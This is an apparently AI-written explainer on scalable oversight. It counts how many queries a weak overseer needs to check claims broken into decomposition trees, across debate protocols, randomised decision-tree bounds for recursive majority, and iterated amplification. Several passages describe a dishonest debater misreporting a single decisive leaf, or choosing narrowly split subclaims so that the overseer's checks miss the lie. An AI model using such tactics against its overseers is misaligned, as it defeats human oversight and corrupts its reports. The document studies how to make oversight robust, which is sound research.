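# How many queries a weak overseer needs: debate and recursive task decomposition

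## What is being counted when an overseer checks a claim by breaking it up?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot judge directly. Many proposals for it rely on decomposition, in which someone splits a hard claim into subclaims, and keeps splitting those until every remaining question is easy enough for the overseer to answer. The overseer is a person, or a weaker model that people already trust. The overseer need not understand the whole claim, but decomposition can produce a very large number of small questions, and answering them takes time. Researchers in computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, have been working out how many answers the overseer needs.

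Research reports written by AI systems illustrate the difficulty. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried to check such reports against the scientific literature. A single report could contain hundreds of verifiable statements, and one difficult statement could take hours to settle, so checking them all was impractical. The researchers also gave PhD-level specialists reports in their own fields and hid among the statements some whose status the researchers already knew. Without assistance, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden statements correctly.

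### The decomposition tree

Suppose one such report concludes that a certain statistical assumption is justified. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the overseer would accept this conclusion if most published papers in the area were correct and supported it. The claim then breaks into one subclaim per paper. Whether a paper is correct is still a large question, so each subclaim breaks up again into claims about the paper's data and methods, and eventually into questions as small as whether the sample size in a table matches the one in the text.

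The result is a decomposition tree, with the original claim as its root and the questions that the overseer can answer directly as its leaves. The depth d is the number of levels of subclaims below the root, and the width q is the number of subclaims under each claim. A combining rule, which Li and colleagues call a one-step aggregator, determines whether a claim is true based on which of its subclaims are true. Under AND, a claim holds only if all its subclaims hold, and under majority it holds if more than half of them do. All parties agree on the rule at the start, but the tree usually grows as the argument proceeds.

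A labelling assigns true or false to every leaf, and the combining rule then determines every claim above, up to the root. One question put to the overseer is a judgement query. The root has q subclaims, each of these has q of its own, and after d levels there are q^d leaves. An overseer who checks everything therefore spends q^d judgement queries, provided that the leaves are distinct. (If every leaf happened to ask the same question, one answer would do for all of them.)

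The example from here on is the ten-level majority tree. Each claim above the leaves has three subclaims and is true if at least two of them are true, so the tree has 3^10 = 59,049 distinct leaves. *Improved bounds for the randomized decision tree complexity of recursive majority* (Magniez, Nayak and colleagues, 2013) defines the same tree as a recursive function. At height zero, the function returns its one input. At height h, it takes the majority of three copies of the function of height h − 1, each reading its own third of the 3^h inputs. At one minute per leaf, an overseer would need 984 hours to answer all the leaves, or about half a year of full-time work.

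Polling a random sample of the leaves does not solve this problem. In a split labelling, two of every claim's three subclaims have the same label as the claim and the third has the opposite label. In that case 29,525 leaves agree with the root and 29,524 disagree, so a random sample would divide about evenly whether the root is true or false. In other labellings the root can be true when only 1,024 leaves are, since two true subclaims are enough at each of the ten levels. A checker therefore has to use the structure of the tree to learn anything about the root.

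Two well-known proposals check a claim by breaking it up. In iterated amplification, a person answers a question with the help of a trained model that handles the subquestions. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes this person as working on a local slice of the tree of questions, whereas in debate two competing systems take a single vertical path through it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*, arguing that one path chosen by strong opponents is evidence about the entire tree.

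### Four costs that go by the name of efficiency

In a debate, the overseer acts as judge, Alice makes a claim and breaks it into parts, and Bob disputes it. Researchers have called several such arrangements efficient, using the word in at least four different senses.

Judgement queries measure human labour. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to an earlier paper on debate, distinguishes efficiency for the human judge from efficiency for the AIs, and gives the example of a model carrying out a meta-analysis on caffeine and learning. Under its plan, the model must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of human judgement, so for each study the model predicts what an expert would say. The post counts only the questions that the judge puts to an actual person, and not the model's predictions, however many it makes.

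Transcript queries are the bits that the judge reads from the input or from what the debaters wrote. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that about 20 of them can suffice for an input of a million bits. This count deliberately excludes the length of the transcript, and it assumes debaters of unlimited power. A bit is also a much smaller unit than a judgement, since reading one takes an instant and answering a leaf question may take an hour. The paper's list of open problems includes how questions about human values would affect the total budget.

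The debaters' computation is the work that Alice and Bob do before the judge sees anything. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) separately reports the debaters' running time, the judge's running time, and the number of queries the judge makes to human judgement for every protocol.

The last quantity is the number of debates. A debate that follows one path may miss the flaw. If each independent debate finds the flaw with probability p, it takes 1/p debates on average to find it. Each debate may end in its own judgement query, so a small p can multiply the human labour.

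The ten-level majority tree shows how much these counts can differ. Alice writes down a truth value for every claim and leaf, 88,573 entries in all. Bob then names one entry that he says is wrong, which takes at most 17 bits. If he names a claim above the leaves, the judge reads that entry and the three below it and works out the majority, which takes no judgement queries. If he names a leaf, the judge reads Alice's entry and answers the leaf question, which takes one judgement query. Suppose the root is false, and Alice makes it look true by misreporting a single leaf that decides the outcome. Every other entry is correct given that lie, so whether the judge catches it depends on which entry Bob names.

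| Cost | Bob can work out every leaf | Bob names a leaf at random |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement queries per debate | 1 | 1 |
| Bits the judge reads per debate | 18 | 18 |
| Leaves that Bob works out | up to 59,049 | none |
| Debates until the lie comes to light, on average | 1 | 59,049 |
| Judgement queries in total, on average | 1 | 59,049 |

Both columns can correctly be described as one judgement per debate, but the debaters do the work the tree requires in the left-hand column, while all of it goes back to the overseer in the right-hand column. Li and colleagues likewise note that, for trees in general, a single judgement query can be enough but the computation still grows like q^d, which they consider infeasible in most cases.

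### Exponential in the depth, polynomial in the leaves

Many of the results in this area take the form c^d for some base c. Such a cost is exponential in the depth, which sounds prohibitive. But the number of leaves is exponential in the depth as well. If the tree has N = q^d leaves, then d is the logarithm of N to base q, and

c^d = N^(log_q c),

which is a power of N and therefore polynomial in it. The theorems usually state costs in terms of n, the length of the original question, and assume that d is at most a constant multiple of log n. For a fixed width, q^d is then polynomial in n too. So the usual dividing line in complexity theory, with polynomial costs on one side and exponential ones on the other, does not separate clever checking from checking everything. The base c does.

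In the ten-level majority tree, a base of 3 means querying all 59,049 leaves. A base of 2.5 would take about 9,500 queries, a base of 2 would take 1,024, and a base of 1.5 only 58. The gap widens with depth. At twenty levels the tree has about 3.5 billion leaves, while bases of 2 and 1.5 give roughly a million and 3,300 queries. The gap can be even larger in wide trees. Li and colleagues describe majorities over 99 papers for which the base is 4, provided that about two thirds of the papers support the claim. Three levels of such majorities contain 970,299 leaves, but the number of debates their protocol needs is proportional to 4^3, or 64, with an additional factor of log n if the overseer wants near-certainty.

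### What a guarantee covers

A protocol consists of the rules of the debate and the judge's procedure for choosing a winner. It should satisfy completeness, which means that Alice can win with a correct claim whatever Bob does, and soundness, which means that Bob can defeat an incorrect claim whatever Alice does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras attach a probability to each property. If the claim is correct, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c (a different c from the base above), and if it is incorrect, an honest Bob keeps her probability of winning to at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. Both properties must hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap between c and s.

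Some protocols can err in only one direction. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice never loses as long as she has a suitable way of decomposing her claim, but a dishonest Alice may survive a single debate with high probability. The overseer can improve soundness by repeating the debate, and doesn't need to take a majority over the outcomes, because a single loss is enough to show that Alice is dishonest.

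Guarantees also differ in which questions they cover. A worst-case guarantee holds for every question, while an average-case guarantee holds over some distribution of questions and allows failure on a few of them every time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves average-case soundness, which is enough for training to reward honesty on all but a small fraction of questions. Whether that is acceptable depends on which questions are in that fraction, since even a 1% failure rate may be too high if the failures concern something irreversible.

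The worst case for query counts is the labelling that requires the most queries, and that number depends on whether the checker uses randomness. A deterministic checker chooses each question by a fixed rule based on the answers so far. An adversary who knows the rule can pick a labelling that leaves every majority undecided until its last subclaim, which forces the checker to query all 59,049 leaves of the ten-level majority tree. A randomised checker picks its questions partly at random, so its queries are counted by their expected number. When three subclaims split two to one, two picked at random agree one time in three, and the checker can then skip the third. The adversary can't prevent this because it chooses the labelling before the checker makes its random choices. The saving therefore holds even in the worst case, unlike one that relies on the questions themselves being typical.

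Randomness saves more of some resources than of others. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, a deterministic judge must make at least log₂ n transcript queries, and *Debate is efficient with your time* shows that a randomised judge with error probability at most one third still needs at least log₂ n − 3.

### Judgement as a black box

All of this work treats the overseer's judgement as a black box. A checker can ask it questions and get answers, but cannot see or use how it produced them. Complexity theorists call this an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses the term for both human judgement and an external database such as the web.

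The assumption rules out some powerful tools. In the classical theory of interactive proofs, a weak verifier can check an enormous computation by questioning one untrusted prover, with no opponent. The best-known method rewrites the computation as a statement about polynomials and tests it at random points. This works if the verifier has an exact mathematical description of the computation. No one has such a description of how a lawyer decides that a contract clause is sound, and most of the random points would not correspond to any question one could ask a lawyer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the main theorems of the classical theory are false for computations that can consult a black box. They recover efficient checking by making two provers compete. Proofs that a checker needs at least a certain number of queries rest on the same assumption, and might not hold if the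 checker could exploit some known regularity in the overseer's answers.

The simplest form of the model also assumes that every answer is correct and repeatable. This is an idealisation, and other versions drop it. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate also covers answers that vary at random when a question is repeated. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers an overseer who is wrong on a small fraction of questions without anyone knowing which. An accuracy of 60.8% is far from either case. The statements that the specialists in *DeepFact* got wrong are better thought of as claims higher up the tree, which someone would have to break down further before an overseer's answers could serve as leaves.

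## How many answers must an overseer collect without help?

An overseer working alone has the decomposition tree and can answer any leaf question, but nobody suggests which leaves to answer. To find out whether the root is true, the overseer answers one leaf, uses the answer to choose the next one, and continues until the answers determine the root's value. Complexity theorists have studied this procedure since the 1980s, and recursive majority of three is one of their main test cases. Ravi Boppana proposed it as an example of a function for which random choices reduce the number of queries needed, and Saks and Wigderson discussed it in a 1986 paper on evaluating game trees.

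### Decision trees

The standard model is the decision tree, a flowchart of questions. Unlike a decomposition tree, it describes the order in which someone checks the leaves. Each box names one leaf. The checker follows one arrow if the answer is true and another if it is false, until an arrow ends in a verdict on the root. The query count for a given labelling is the number of boxes along the route. Calculation between queries does not add to this count, however long it takes.

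The deterministic query complexity is the number of queries the best flowchart makes on its worst labelling. A randomised checker picks its flowchart at random from some collection, which is equivalent to tossing coins along the way. The randomised query complexity is the expected number of queries the best such checker makes on its worst labelling, which the adversary fixes before the checker picks a flowchart.

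A zero-error checker, or Las Vegas algorithm, always reaches the right verdict, and its random choices affect only how long it takes. A checker with error δ, or Monte Carlo algorithm, reaches the wrong verdict with probability at most δ on any labelling.

### A deterministic checker has to read every leaf

Against a deterministic checker, the adversary can wait to choose each label until the checker asks for it. This gives the adversary no extra advantage, because it could have predicted every question and fixed the same labels beforehand.

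For each claim, the adversary makes the first subclaim that the checker finishes true and the second false, so the third decides the majority. Consider a claim directly above three leaves. Its truth value equals the label of the leaf the checker reads last, and the adversary doesn't choose that label until the checker reads it. The claim therefore behaves like a single leaf whose label is still open, so the same argument applies at each level up to the root. The root stays undecided until the checker has read all 3^d leaves, and the adversary ends up with a split labelling.

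### Two subclaims at random, and the third if they disagree

The checker can defeat this strategy by choosing at random. In the simplest method, which Magniez and colleagues call naive, it picks two of a claim's three subclaims at random and evaluates each by the same method. It evaluates the third only if those two disagree.

When the subclaims divide two to one, the first two agree one time in three, so the expected number of evaluations is

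2·(1/3) + 3·(2/3) = 8/3.

If all three subclaims agree, two evaluations are enough, so the two-to-one split is the worst case. The expected query counts multiply from level to level because the coin tosses inside a subclaim are independent of those that led the checker to it. Let T(h) be the expected number of queries for a claim h levels above the leaves. On a split labelling, T(0) = 1 and T(h) = (8/3)·T(h−1), so a tree of depth d takes (8/3)^d queries on average. For the ten-level majority tree, this is 18,184 queries, or 31% of the leaves. At a minute each, they take 303 hours, compared with 984 for all the leaves.

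*An improved lower bound for the randomized decision tree complexity* (Leonardos, 2012) shows that no randomized method can guarantee fewer than 8/3 expected queries for a single majority of three leaves. Using the best method for one majority recursively over d levels gives (8/3)^d. Saks and Wigderson observed in 1986 that this is not optimal, although the corresponding method is optimal for trees of two-input NAND gates.

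### Sampling one level further down

The simple method finishes one subclaim before starting another. A checker can do slightly better by sampling parts of two subclaims before deciding which to finish.

In the algorithm of Magniez and colleagues, the checker picks two subclaims at random and evaluates one random part of each. In a split labelling, a random part has the same truth value as its subclaim two times in three, so it serves as a hint. If the two hints agree, the two subclaims probably agree too, and the checker starts finishing them. If the hints differ, it evaluates the third subclaim in full, then finishes whichever of the first two had a hint that matches the third. The checker also changes its plan when a hint proves wrong. For example, if the hints agreed but the first subclaim turns out to have the opposite value, it evaluates the third subclaim before returning to the second.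 A separate routine finishes partly evaluated claims, using a hint of its own, and the two routines call each other recursively down the tree.

To count the queries, let T(h) now stand for the worst-case expected cost of evaluating a claim of height h from scratch with this algorithm. Let M(h) be the cost of finishing such a claim when the checker already knows one subclaim and that subclaim is on the majority side, and let m(h) be the cost when it is the odd one out. At height one, M(1) = 3/2, because the next leaf settles the claim half the time, and m(1) = 2, because the checker needs both remaining leaves. For taller trees,

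T(h) = 2·T(h−2) + (23/27)·T(h−1) + (26/27)·M(h−1) + (18/27)·m(h−1).

The first term counts the queries used for the two hints. The checker then evaluates the third subclaim with probability 23/27, and on average finishes 44/27 of the two that it sampled. In total it completes an average of 67/27 subclaims, or about 2.48, compared with 2.67 for the simple method. Hints for subclaims that the checker never finishes offset part of this reduction. On a two-level tree, the new method uses an average of 571/81 queries and the simple one 576/81, a difference of about one sixteenth of a query.

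M(h) and m(h) have similar recurrences, and together they give a total of at most 1.007·2.64944^d queries. In 2003, Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar published an earlier method of this kind, which uses 1.004·2.65622^d queries and was the first progress on the problem in 17 years. The two bases differ by less than 0.3%. Magniez and colleagues conjecture that sampling three or more levels down would reduce the number of queries further, but the formulas for that number become unmanageable.

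### Why no checker can do much better

A lower bound has to hold for every possible checker. The usual way to prove one is to draw the labelling at random, because a checker collects at least as many answers on its worst labelling as it does on average. Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar drew it uniformly from the split labellings.

In a split labelling, one can start at the root, move to the subclaim that disagrees with the other two, then to the dissenting subclaim below that one, and so on down to a leaf. Magniez and colleagues call this leaf the absolute minority. Changing its label has no effect on the root, so reading it is a wasted query, but the checker cannot tell in advance which leaf it is. Let p_h be the smallest probability of reading it that any checker can achieve in a tree of height h. Let I(h, k) be the smallest expected number of queries that fall below the claim k steps along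 this path, so that I(h, 0) is the total cost and I(h, h) is p_h. Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar proved that

I(h, k) ≥ I(h, k+1) + 2·I(h−1, k).

For k = 0, the inequality means the total number of queries is at least twice the number for a tree one level shorter, plus the number the checker makes inside the dissenting subclaim. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives a sum with binomial coefficients. If p_h is at least a·q^h for some constants a and q, that sum is at least a·(2 + q)^h.

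The simple method has the same form. It evaluates the dissenting subclaim two-thirds of the time at every level, so q is 2/3 and the base is 2 + 2/3. Showing how far any other checker could reduce q gives a lower bound.

Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar used only the fact that a checker with error δ must read at least one leaf with probability 1 − 2δ. That leaf is the absolute minority with probability 3^(−h), so q is at least 1/3 and the base at least 7/3. In 2011, Magniez and colleagues raised q to 1/2 by embedding a shorter tree in a taller one. They replaced each leaf y of the shorter tree with three leaves in random order, one labelled y, one true and one false. The majority of these is y, so any checker for the taller tree also solves the shorter one, and it uses a real query only when it reads the leaf labelled y. They examined every way of querying three leaves and showed that the checker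 reads the absolute minority of the shorter tree at most twice as often as that of the taller one. Adding a level therefore at most halves p, so the base is at least 2.5.

Even for a single majority, which takes 8/3 queries on average, this argument gives a lower bound of only 2.5. This is because the proof has to allow for a checker that has already learned the claim's outcome from other parts of the tree. That checker could read one leaf and continue only if the leaf disagreed with that outcome. According to *Lower bounds for uniform read-once threshold formulae* (2022), every technique so far gives 2.5 when applied one level at a time.

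The later improvements come from treating several levels together:

- Leonardos reached a base of 2.55 by working upwards from the leaves. The proof collapses nine leaves into three, and shows that the checker's total cost does not rise even if each of the three costs 2.55 times as much to read. An earlier version contained a serious error, which Jeff Steif pointed out.
- Magniez and colleagues hid trees two, three and four levels deep. The two-level case gives 2.54006 by hand, and a short Python program gives 2.57143 for four levels. The program had to consider 246,792 kinds of partial information that a checker might have. For five levels there would be about 2.5 quadrillion.
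- Göös and Jayram (2015), in *A Composition Theorem for Conical Juntas*, reached 2.596. A conical junta is a weighted sum of statements such as "leaf 1 is true and leaf 5 is false", with no negative weights. Every zero-error checker can be rewritten as one with the same average cost, so a lower bound for juntas also applies to checkers.

Göös and Jayram used linear programming to find bounds for small trees, and their composition theorem multiplies these bounds when one tree sits on top of another. The bounds were 5/2 for one level, 20/3 for two and 35/2 for three. The cube root of 35/2 gives a bound of 2.596 per level. They left the four-level case open.

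### The numbers for ten levels

The table applies these results to the ten-level majority tree, for a checker that never errs. Göös and Jayram state their theorem without an explicit constant, but stacking two three-level trees and two two-level trees, in any order, makes ten levels and gives (35/2)²·(20/3)².

| Result | Queries at depth d | Queries at d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every leaf | 3^d | 59,049 |
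| Two at random, then the third | (8/3)^d | 18,184 |
| Method of Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar | at most 1.004·2.65622^d | 17,554 |
| Method of Magniez and colleagues | at most 1.007·2.64944^d | 17,162 |
| Lower bound of Göös and Jayram | at least a constant times 2.596^d | 13,611 |
| Lower bound of Leonardos | at least (8/3)·2.55^(d−1) | 12,157 |
| Lower bound of Magniez and colleagues, 2011 | at least 2.5^d | 9,537 |
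| Lower bound of Magniez and colleagues, 2013 | at least (1/2)·2.57143^d | 6,320 |
| Lower bound of Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar | at least (7/3)^d | 4,784 |

At ten levels, the constant factors affect the lower bounds considerably. The 2013 bound has a higher base than Leonardos's, but its factor of one half makes it only about half as large. It would overtake Leonardos's bound at 89 levels, in a tree with more than 10^42 leaves. The constants hardly affect the upper bounds. Computing the best method's recurrences step by step gives 17,125 queries, slightly below the 17,162 from the formula.

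The worst-case number of queries needed to check the ten-level majority tree without error therefore lies between 13,611 and 17,125, or 23% to 29% of the leaves. At one minute per leaf, that is 227 to 285 hours. The elaborate method uses about 6% fewer queries than the simple one, and no future method can reduce the simple method's total by more than about 25%.

### Allowing some mistakes

An overseer might accept an occasional wrong verdict in return for less work. A crude method is to guess the verdict with probability 2δ and run the full check otherwise. Half the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is δ, and the expected number of queries falls by a fraction 2δ. An error rate of one in ten therefore means 20% fewer expected queries. Leonardos's lower bound is also multiplied by 1 − 2δ, which reduces it from 12,157 to 9,726.

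This saving does not grow with depth, and Al-Dhalaan and Ben-David (2026) proved in *Monte Carlo to Las Vegas for Recursively Composed Functions* that allowing error cannot lower the base either. They define the base as the limit, as the number of levels k grows, of the k-th root of the number of answers needed, and show that this limit exists. They then turn a checker that sometimes errs into one that never does. At each claim, the new checker runs the fallible one several times on every subclaim to guess reliably whether it is true. It then picks the set of subclaims that would settle the claim with the fewest answers if the guesses were right, which for majority means two that agree. It verifies only those subclaims, using the same error-free procedure.

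The extra queries this conversion requires become negligible in the limit unless proving the answer takes more queries than finding it. Proving a majority takes two subclaims at each level, so the number of queries grows like 2^d, well below 2.59^d. The base for majority of three is therefore the same with and without error.

The exact value of this base was still unknown in January 2026, when Al-Dhalaan and Ben-David placed it between 2.596 and 2.650. There was also no known general procedure for computing the base to any desired precision from a combining rule's truth table, even though the table for majority of three has only eight rows.

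### What the bounds mean for an overseer

The number of queries an overseer needs without help provably grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. Each extra level of majorities multiplies the worst-case number by about 2.6, even with the best possible method. For a tree with N leaves, the number lies between roughly N^0.868 and N^0.887, so the overseer reads a smaller share of the leaves as the tree grows. But at twenty levels the best known method can still need about 292 million queries, which would take one person more than 2,400 years of full-time work at a minute each.

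The base of the exponential differs for other combining rules, but randomness can reduce the number of queries only so far for any of them. Magniez and colleagues cite a general result that a zero-error randomised checker needs at least the square root of the number of queries a deterministic checker needs. If a deterministic checker has to read all q^d leaves, a randomised one still needs at least q^(d/2) queries, which is also exponential in the depth.

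The lower bounds for majority hold even if nobody tailors the labels to the checker's method, because a split labelling drawn at random is already hard on average. The difficulty comes from close divisions at every level, and labellings without them can need far fewer queries. The overseer may have little control over how close the divisions are when Alice chooses how to break up the claim, since a dishonest Alice could prefer subclaims that divide closely.

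The theorems also assume distinct leaves. Real arguments often use the same fact in several places, so an overseer who recognises the repetition may need fewer queries than the bounds suggest.

Most of the lone overseer's effort goes into finding the right leaves. In the ten-level majority tree, some set of 1,024 leaves is always enough to prove the verdict. An overseer who doesn't know where those leaves are must read, on average, at least 13 times as many in the worst case, so a helper who does know could save much of that reading.

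## Does the cost depend on how subclaims combine and how the answers fall?

The range of 13,611 to 17,125 queries applies to majorities of three on the hardest labellings. A lone overseer may face easier labellings, and many arguments combine their subclaims by another rule. Either difference can change the base of the exponential.

### The same tree with different labels

The simple randomised method evaluates a claim's third subclaim only if the first two disagree. At each level, the expected number of subclaims it evaluates per claim is therefore 2 plus the probability of a disagreement, which depends on the labelling.

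If all the leaves have the same label, no two subclaims disagree, so the method evaluates exactly two subclaims for each claim it breaks down. In the ten-level majority tree, that comes to 1,024 leaves.

Now suppose a separate fair coin toss decides whether each leaf is true. Because majority treats true and false symmetrically, every claim higher up is also true with probability one half. Two subclaims then disagree half the time, which gives 2.5 evaluations per level and about 9,537 queries in total. In a split labelling they disagree two-thirds of the time, which gives 8/3 evaluations per level and about 18,184 queries.

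For fair-coin leaves, *Noise sensitivity from fractional query algorithms and the axis-aligned Laplacian* (2022) gives a better method than the simple one, with a base of about 2.48. A lower bound comes from the influence of each leaf, which is the probability that changing its label would change the root. A leaf can change the claim above it only if its two siblings disagree, which happens half the time. The same condition applies at each of the ten levels, so each leaf has an influence of 1/2^10. The influences of all 59,049 leaves add up to (3/2)^10, or about 58. By an inequality due to O'Donnell and Servedio, the average number of queries is at least the square of this sum, 2.25^10, or about 3,325. Peres, Schramm and colleagues prove the inequality in a few lines in *Random-Turn Hex and Other Selection Games*, but they could not determine the most efficient method for this tree.

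### When a sample of leaves is enough

Coin tosses that favour one side make the tree much easier. Let each leaf be true with probability p, independently of the others. A claim just above the leaves is true if all three of its leaves are true, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is

3p² − 2p³,

and the same formula gives the next level from this one. Starting from 0.6, the probabilities are 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899, 0.972 and 0.998 after six levels, and at the root the probability is almost exactly 1. The higher subclaims are nearly unanimous, so the simple method rarely has to evaluate a third one there. It needs about 2,440 queries on average, a quarter of the number for fair coins.

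An overseer who knows that the leaves are independent and equally biased can ignore the tree. The majority of a random sample of 101 leaves is true about 98% of the time, and the root is almost certainly true too.

Sampling leaves works less well as the bias shrinks. Near one half, each level multiplies the distance from one half by about 3/2, so the bias at the leaves must be around (2/3)^d to make a clear difference at the root of a tree with d levels. *Volatility of Boolean functions* (Jonasson and Steif, 2015) describes this threshold: a bias of that order leaves some uncertainty about the root, which disappears as the bias grows much larger. At ten levels, (2/3)^d is 1.7 percentage points, and leaves that are true 51.7% of the time make the root true 99.3% of the time. But an overseer would have to sample about 3,500 leaves to detect so small a bias with 98% reliability. The sample needed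 at the threshold grows like (3/2)^(2d), or 2.25^d, so even sampling requires exponentially many queries as depth increases.

An adversary who can place the labels can make sampling fail even when the bias is large. Suppose a random 60% of the leaves are true, and so is the root. The adversary can make the root false by picking 1,024 leaves that are enough to decide it and making them all false. Only about 614 of those leaves were true before, so the share of true leaves in the whole tree falls from 60% to 59%. A sample of 101 leaves still has a true majority about 97% of the time, which gives the overseer the wrong verdict. The simple method never errs, so it still gives the right verdict here.

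### Other combining rules

The same tree, with ten levels, three subclaims per claim and 59,049 leaves, can combine subclaims with AND instead of majority, as in a proof where every step must hold. An AND of ANDs is one large AND, so only the number of leaves matters. One false leaf refutes the root, but if the root is true, the overseer must read every leaf, since any unread one could be false. If exactly one leaf is false, an overseer who reads in random order finds it after 29,525 queries on average.

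Under parity, a claim is true if an odd number of its subclaims are true. For example, the sign of a long calculation depends on parity if each step either reverses the sign or leaves it unchanged. Changing any single leaf changes the root, so the overseer has to read all 59,049 leaves, whatever their labels are and even if it chooses leaves at random.

Many arguments mix AND with OR. A conclusion may have three requirements, for example, and any one of three pieces of evidence may be enough to meet each requirement. In a tree where AND and OR alternate, the overseer can evaluate subclaims in random order and stop as soon as they settle the claim. The hardest false AND has just one false subclaim, and on average the overseer reads one true subclaim before reaching it. Let A(h) be the expected cost of a claim of height h that takes all three subclaims to settle (a true AND or a false OR),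 and let B(h) be the cost of one that a single subclaim can settle. On the hardest labellings,

A(h) = 3·B(h−1) and B(h) = A(h−1) + B(h−1),

with both costs equal to 1 at the leaves. At ten levels the larger cost is 5,001 queries, little more than a quarter of what the same approach needs for majorities.

Snir analysed this method for trees with two subclaims per claim, and Saks and Wigderson proved that no other method has a lower base. The base is (1 + √33)/4, or about 1.686, so the number of queries for N leaves grows like N^0.753. *Lower bounds for uniform read-once threshold formulae* extends the result to any width. The base is 2.303 for three subclaims and 51.4 for a hundred, so in wide trees the method saves nearly a factor of two per level. Saks and Wigderson also conjectured that randomness helps no function more than it helps the two-subclaim tree, but later researchers found functions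 that it helps more, as Al-Dhalaan and Ben-David recount.

The number of queries depends on the labelling for these trees too. Suppose each claim has two subclaims, the root is an AND, and the leaves are random and independent. Deep trees are then almost always true if more than 38.2% of the leaves are true, and almost always false if fewer are. Peres and colleagues show that exactly at this threshold, the best method uses 1.618^h queries on average for an even height h. At ten levels that is 123 queries, compared with 205 for the simple method on the hardest labelling.

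Majorities over many subclaims can be very hard or fairly easy to evaluate. For trees built from majorities of 99, the formulas in *Lower bounds for uniform read-once threshold formulae* put the worst-case base between 74.5 and 98.04. The hardest known labellings again have the closest possible splits, 50 to 49, where a small sample of subclaims gives almost no information about the majority.

In Li and colleagues' example, by contrast, two thirds of the 99 papers support the claim. A random sample of 25 of them has the right majority about 98% of the time. If every majority in the tree is at least this clear, the overseer can settle each sampled paper by the same method, and the error rate stays at around 3% however many levels the tree has. With three levels, the overseer needs 15,625 queries for a tree of 970,299 leaves. Unlike a sample of the leaves, this procedure follows the structure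 of the tree, so an adversary can defeat it only by making some of the majorities narrower.

### Questions about several leaves at once

So far each query has concerned one leaf. *Parity Decision Tree Complexity is Greater Than Granularity* (Chistopolskaya and Podolskii, 2018) considers a checker that can ask whether an odd number of the leaves in any chosen set are true, which lets it evaluate an entire parity tree with one query.

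In the majority tree, the checker can ask whether two leaves under the same claim differ. If they agree, the claim has their shared truth value, and if they differ, the third leaf decides it. Either way, one question reduces the claim to a single leaf. The tree has 29,524 claims above the leaves, so that many questions reduce it to one leaf, and reading that leaf brings the total to 29,525. Chistopolskaya and Podolskii prove that no deterministic checker can use fewer. The total is about half the number of leaves, but still more than the 18,184 ordinary queries that the simple randomised method needs. For AND, such questions don't help a deterministic checker, which still needs as many queries as there are leaves.

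Blais, Tan and Wan (2015), in *An inequality for the Fourier spectrum of parity decision trees*, had already proved that the majority tree requires at least a constant times 2.25^d of these questions. Their argument also applies to the average number when the leaves are fair coin flips, so that average also grows exponentially with depth. Counting questions may also understate the work involved, since a person might have to judge both leaves to say whether their answers differ.

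### Finding the evidence and checking it

A certificate is a set of leaves whose labels determine the root's value, whatever the labels of the other leaves. Each labelling of the tree has a smallest certificate, and the certificate complexity is the size of the largest of these. It is the number of leaves an overseer must read in the worst case if someone points to the right ones. The overseer doesn't have to trust this person, because those labels alone determine the root's value.

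For the majority tree, the smallest certificate has 2^d leaves however the leaves are labelled, so a ten-level tree needs 1,024. At a minute per leaf, checking a certificate that size takes 17 hours, but finding one with the simple method can take 303.

*Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) calls a certificate a witness and notes that the leaves read by any error-free checker form one. Such a checker must therefore read at least as many leaves as the smallest certificate contains. On a unanimous labelling, the simple method reads only this minimum, because it needs all 1,024 leaves it reads.

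Under Al-Dhalaan and Ben-David's theorem, certainty raises the base only if the base for certificates is larger than the base for a checker that sometimes errs. This is true of clear majorities over 99 papers. If the overseer knows that every split is at least 66 to 33, a sample of 25 gives a reliable guess, but certainty has a base of 34, because 33 papers that agree could be the minority.

The next table compares the four rules on trees with ten levels, three subclaims per claim and 59,049 leaves. The alternating tree uses AND at the root.

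| Combining rule | Queries by the simple method, hardest labelling | Leaves that prove a true root | Leaves that prove a false root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 59,049 | 59,049 | 59,049 |
| AND | 59,049 | 59,049 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 18,184 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| AND and OR in turn | 5,001 | 243 | 243 |

Knowing where to look saves the most queries when subclaims combine by AND and a single leaf is false. Someone who points to that leaf reduces the overseer's queries from an average of 29,525 to one. But if the root is true, pointing to leaves can't reduce the number of queries, because the overseer must check every leaf to prove it.

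## Can a trained model stand in for each branch of the tree?

A helper could judge whole subclaims instead of pointing to leaves. If it reliably reported whether each of the three subclaims just below the root of the ten-level majority tree was true, the overseer could settle the root with two or three questions, without looking at a leaf. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model for this role.

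### One level of the tree per round

Iterated amplification alternates between two steps. In the amplification step, a person asks a model a few subquestions and uses its answers to answer a larger question. In the distillation step, researchers train the model to give the person's final answer without the subquestions. The person can then use the improved model to help with harder questions.

Suppose researchers want a model that can judge many claims, each with its own ten-level majority tree. The overseer first answers a sample of leaf questions, and the model learns to imitate those answers. In the next round, the overseer samples claims one level up, splits each into its three leaf questions, asks the model those questions and takes the majority answer. The model then learns to give that answer directly. The overseer moves on to claims two levels up, whose subclaims are of the kind the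 model has just learned to judge. After ten such rounds, the model has been trained on the root claims.

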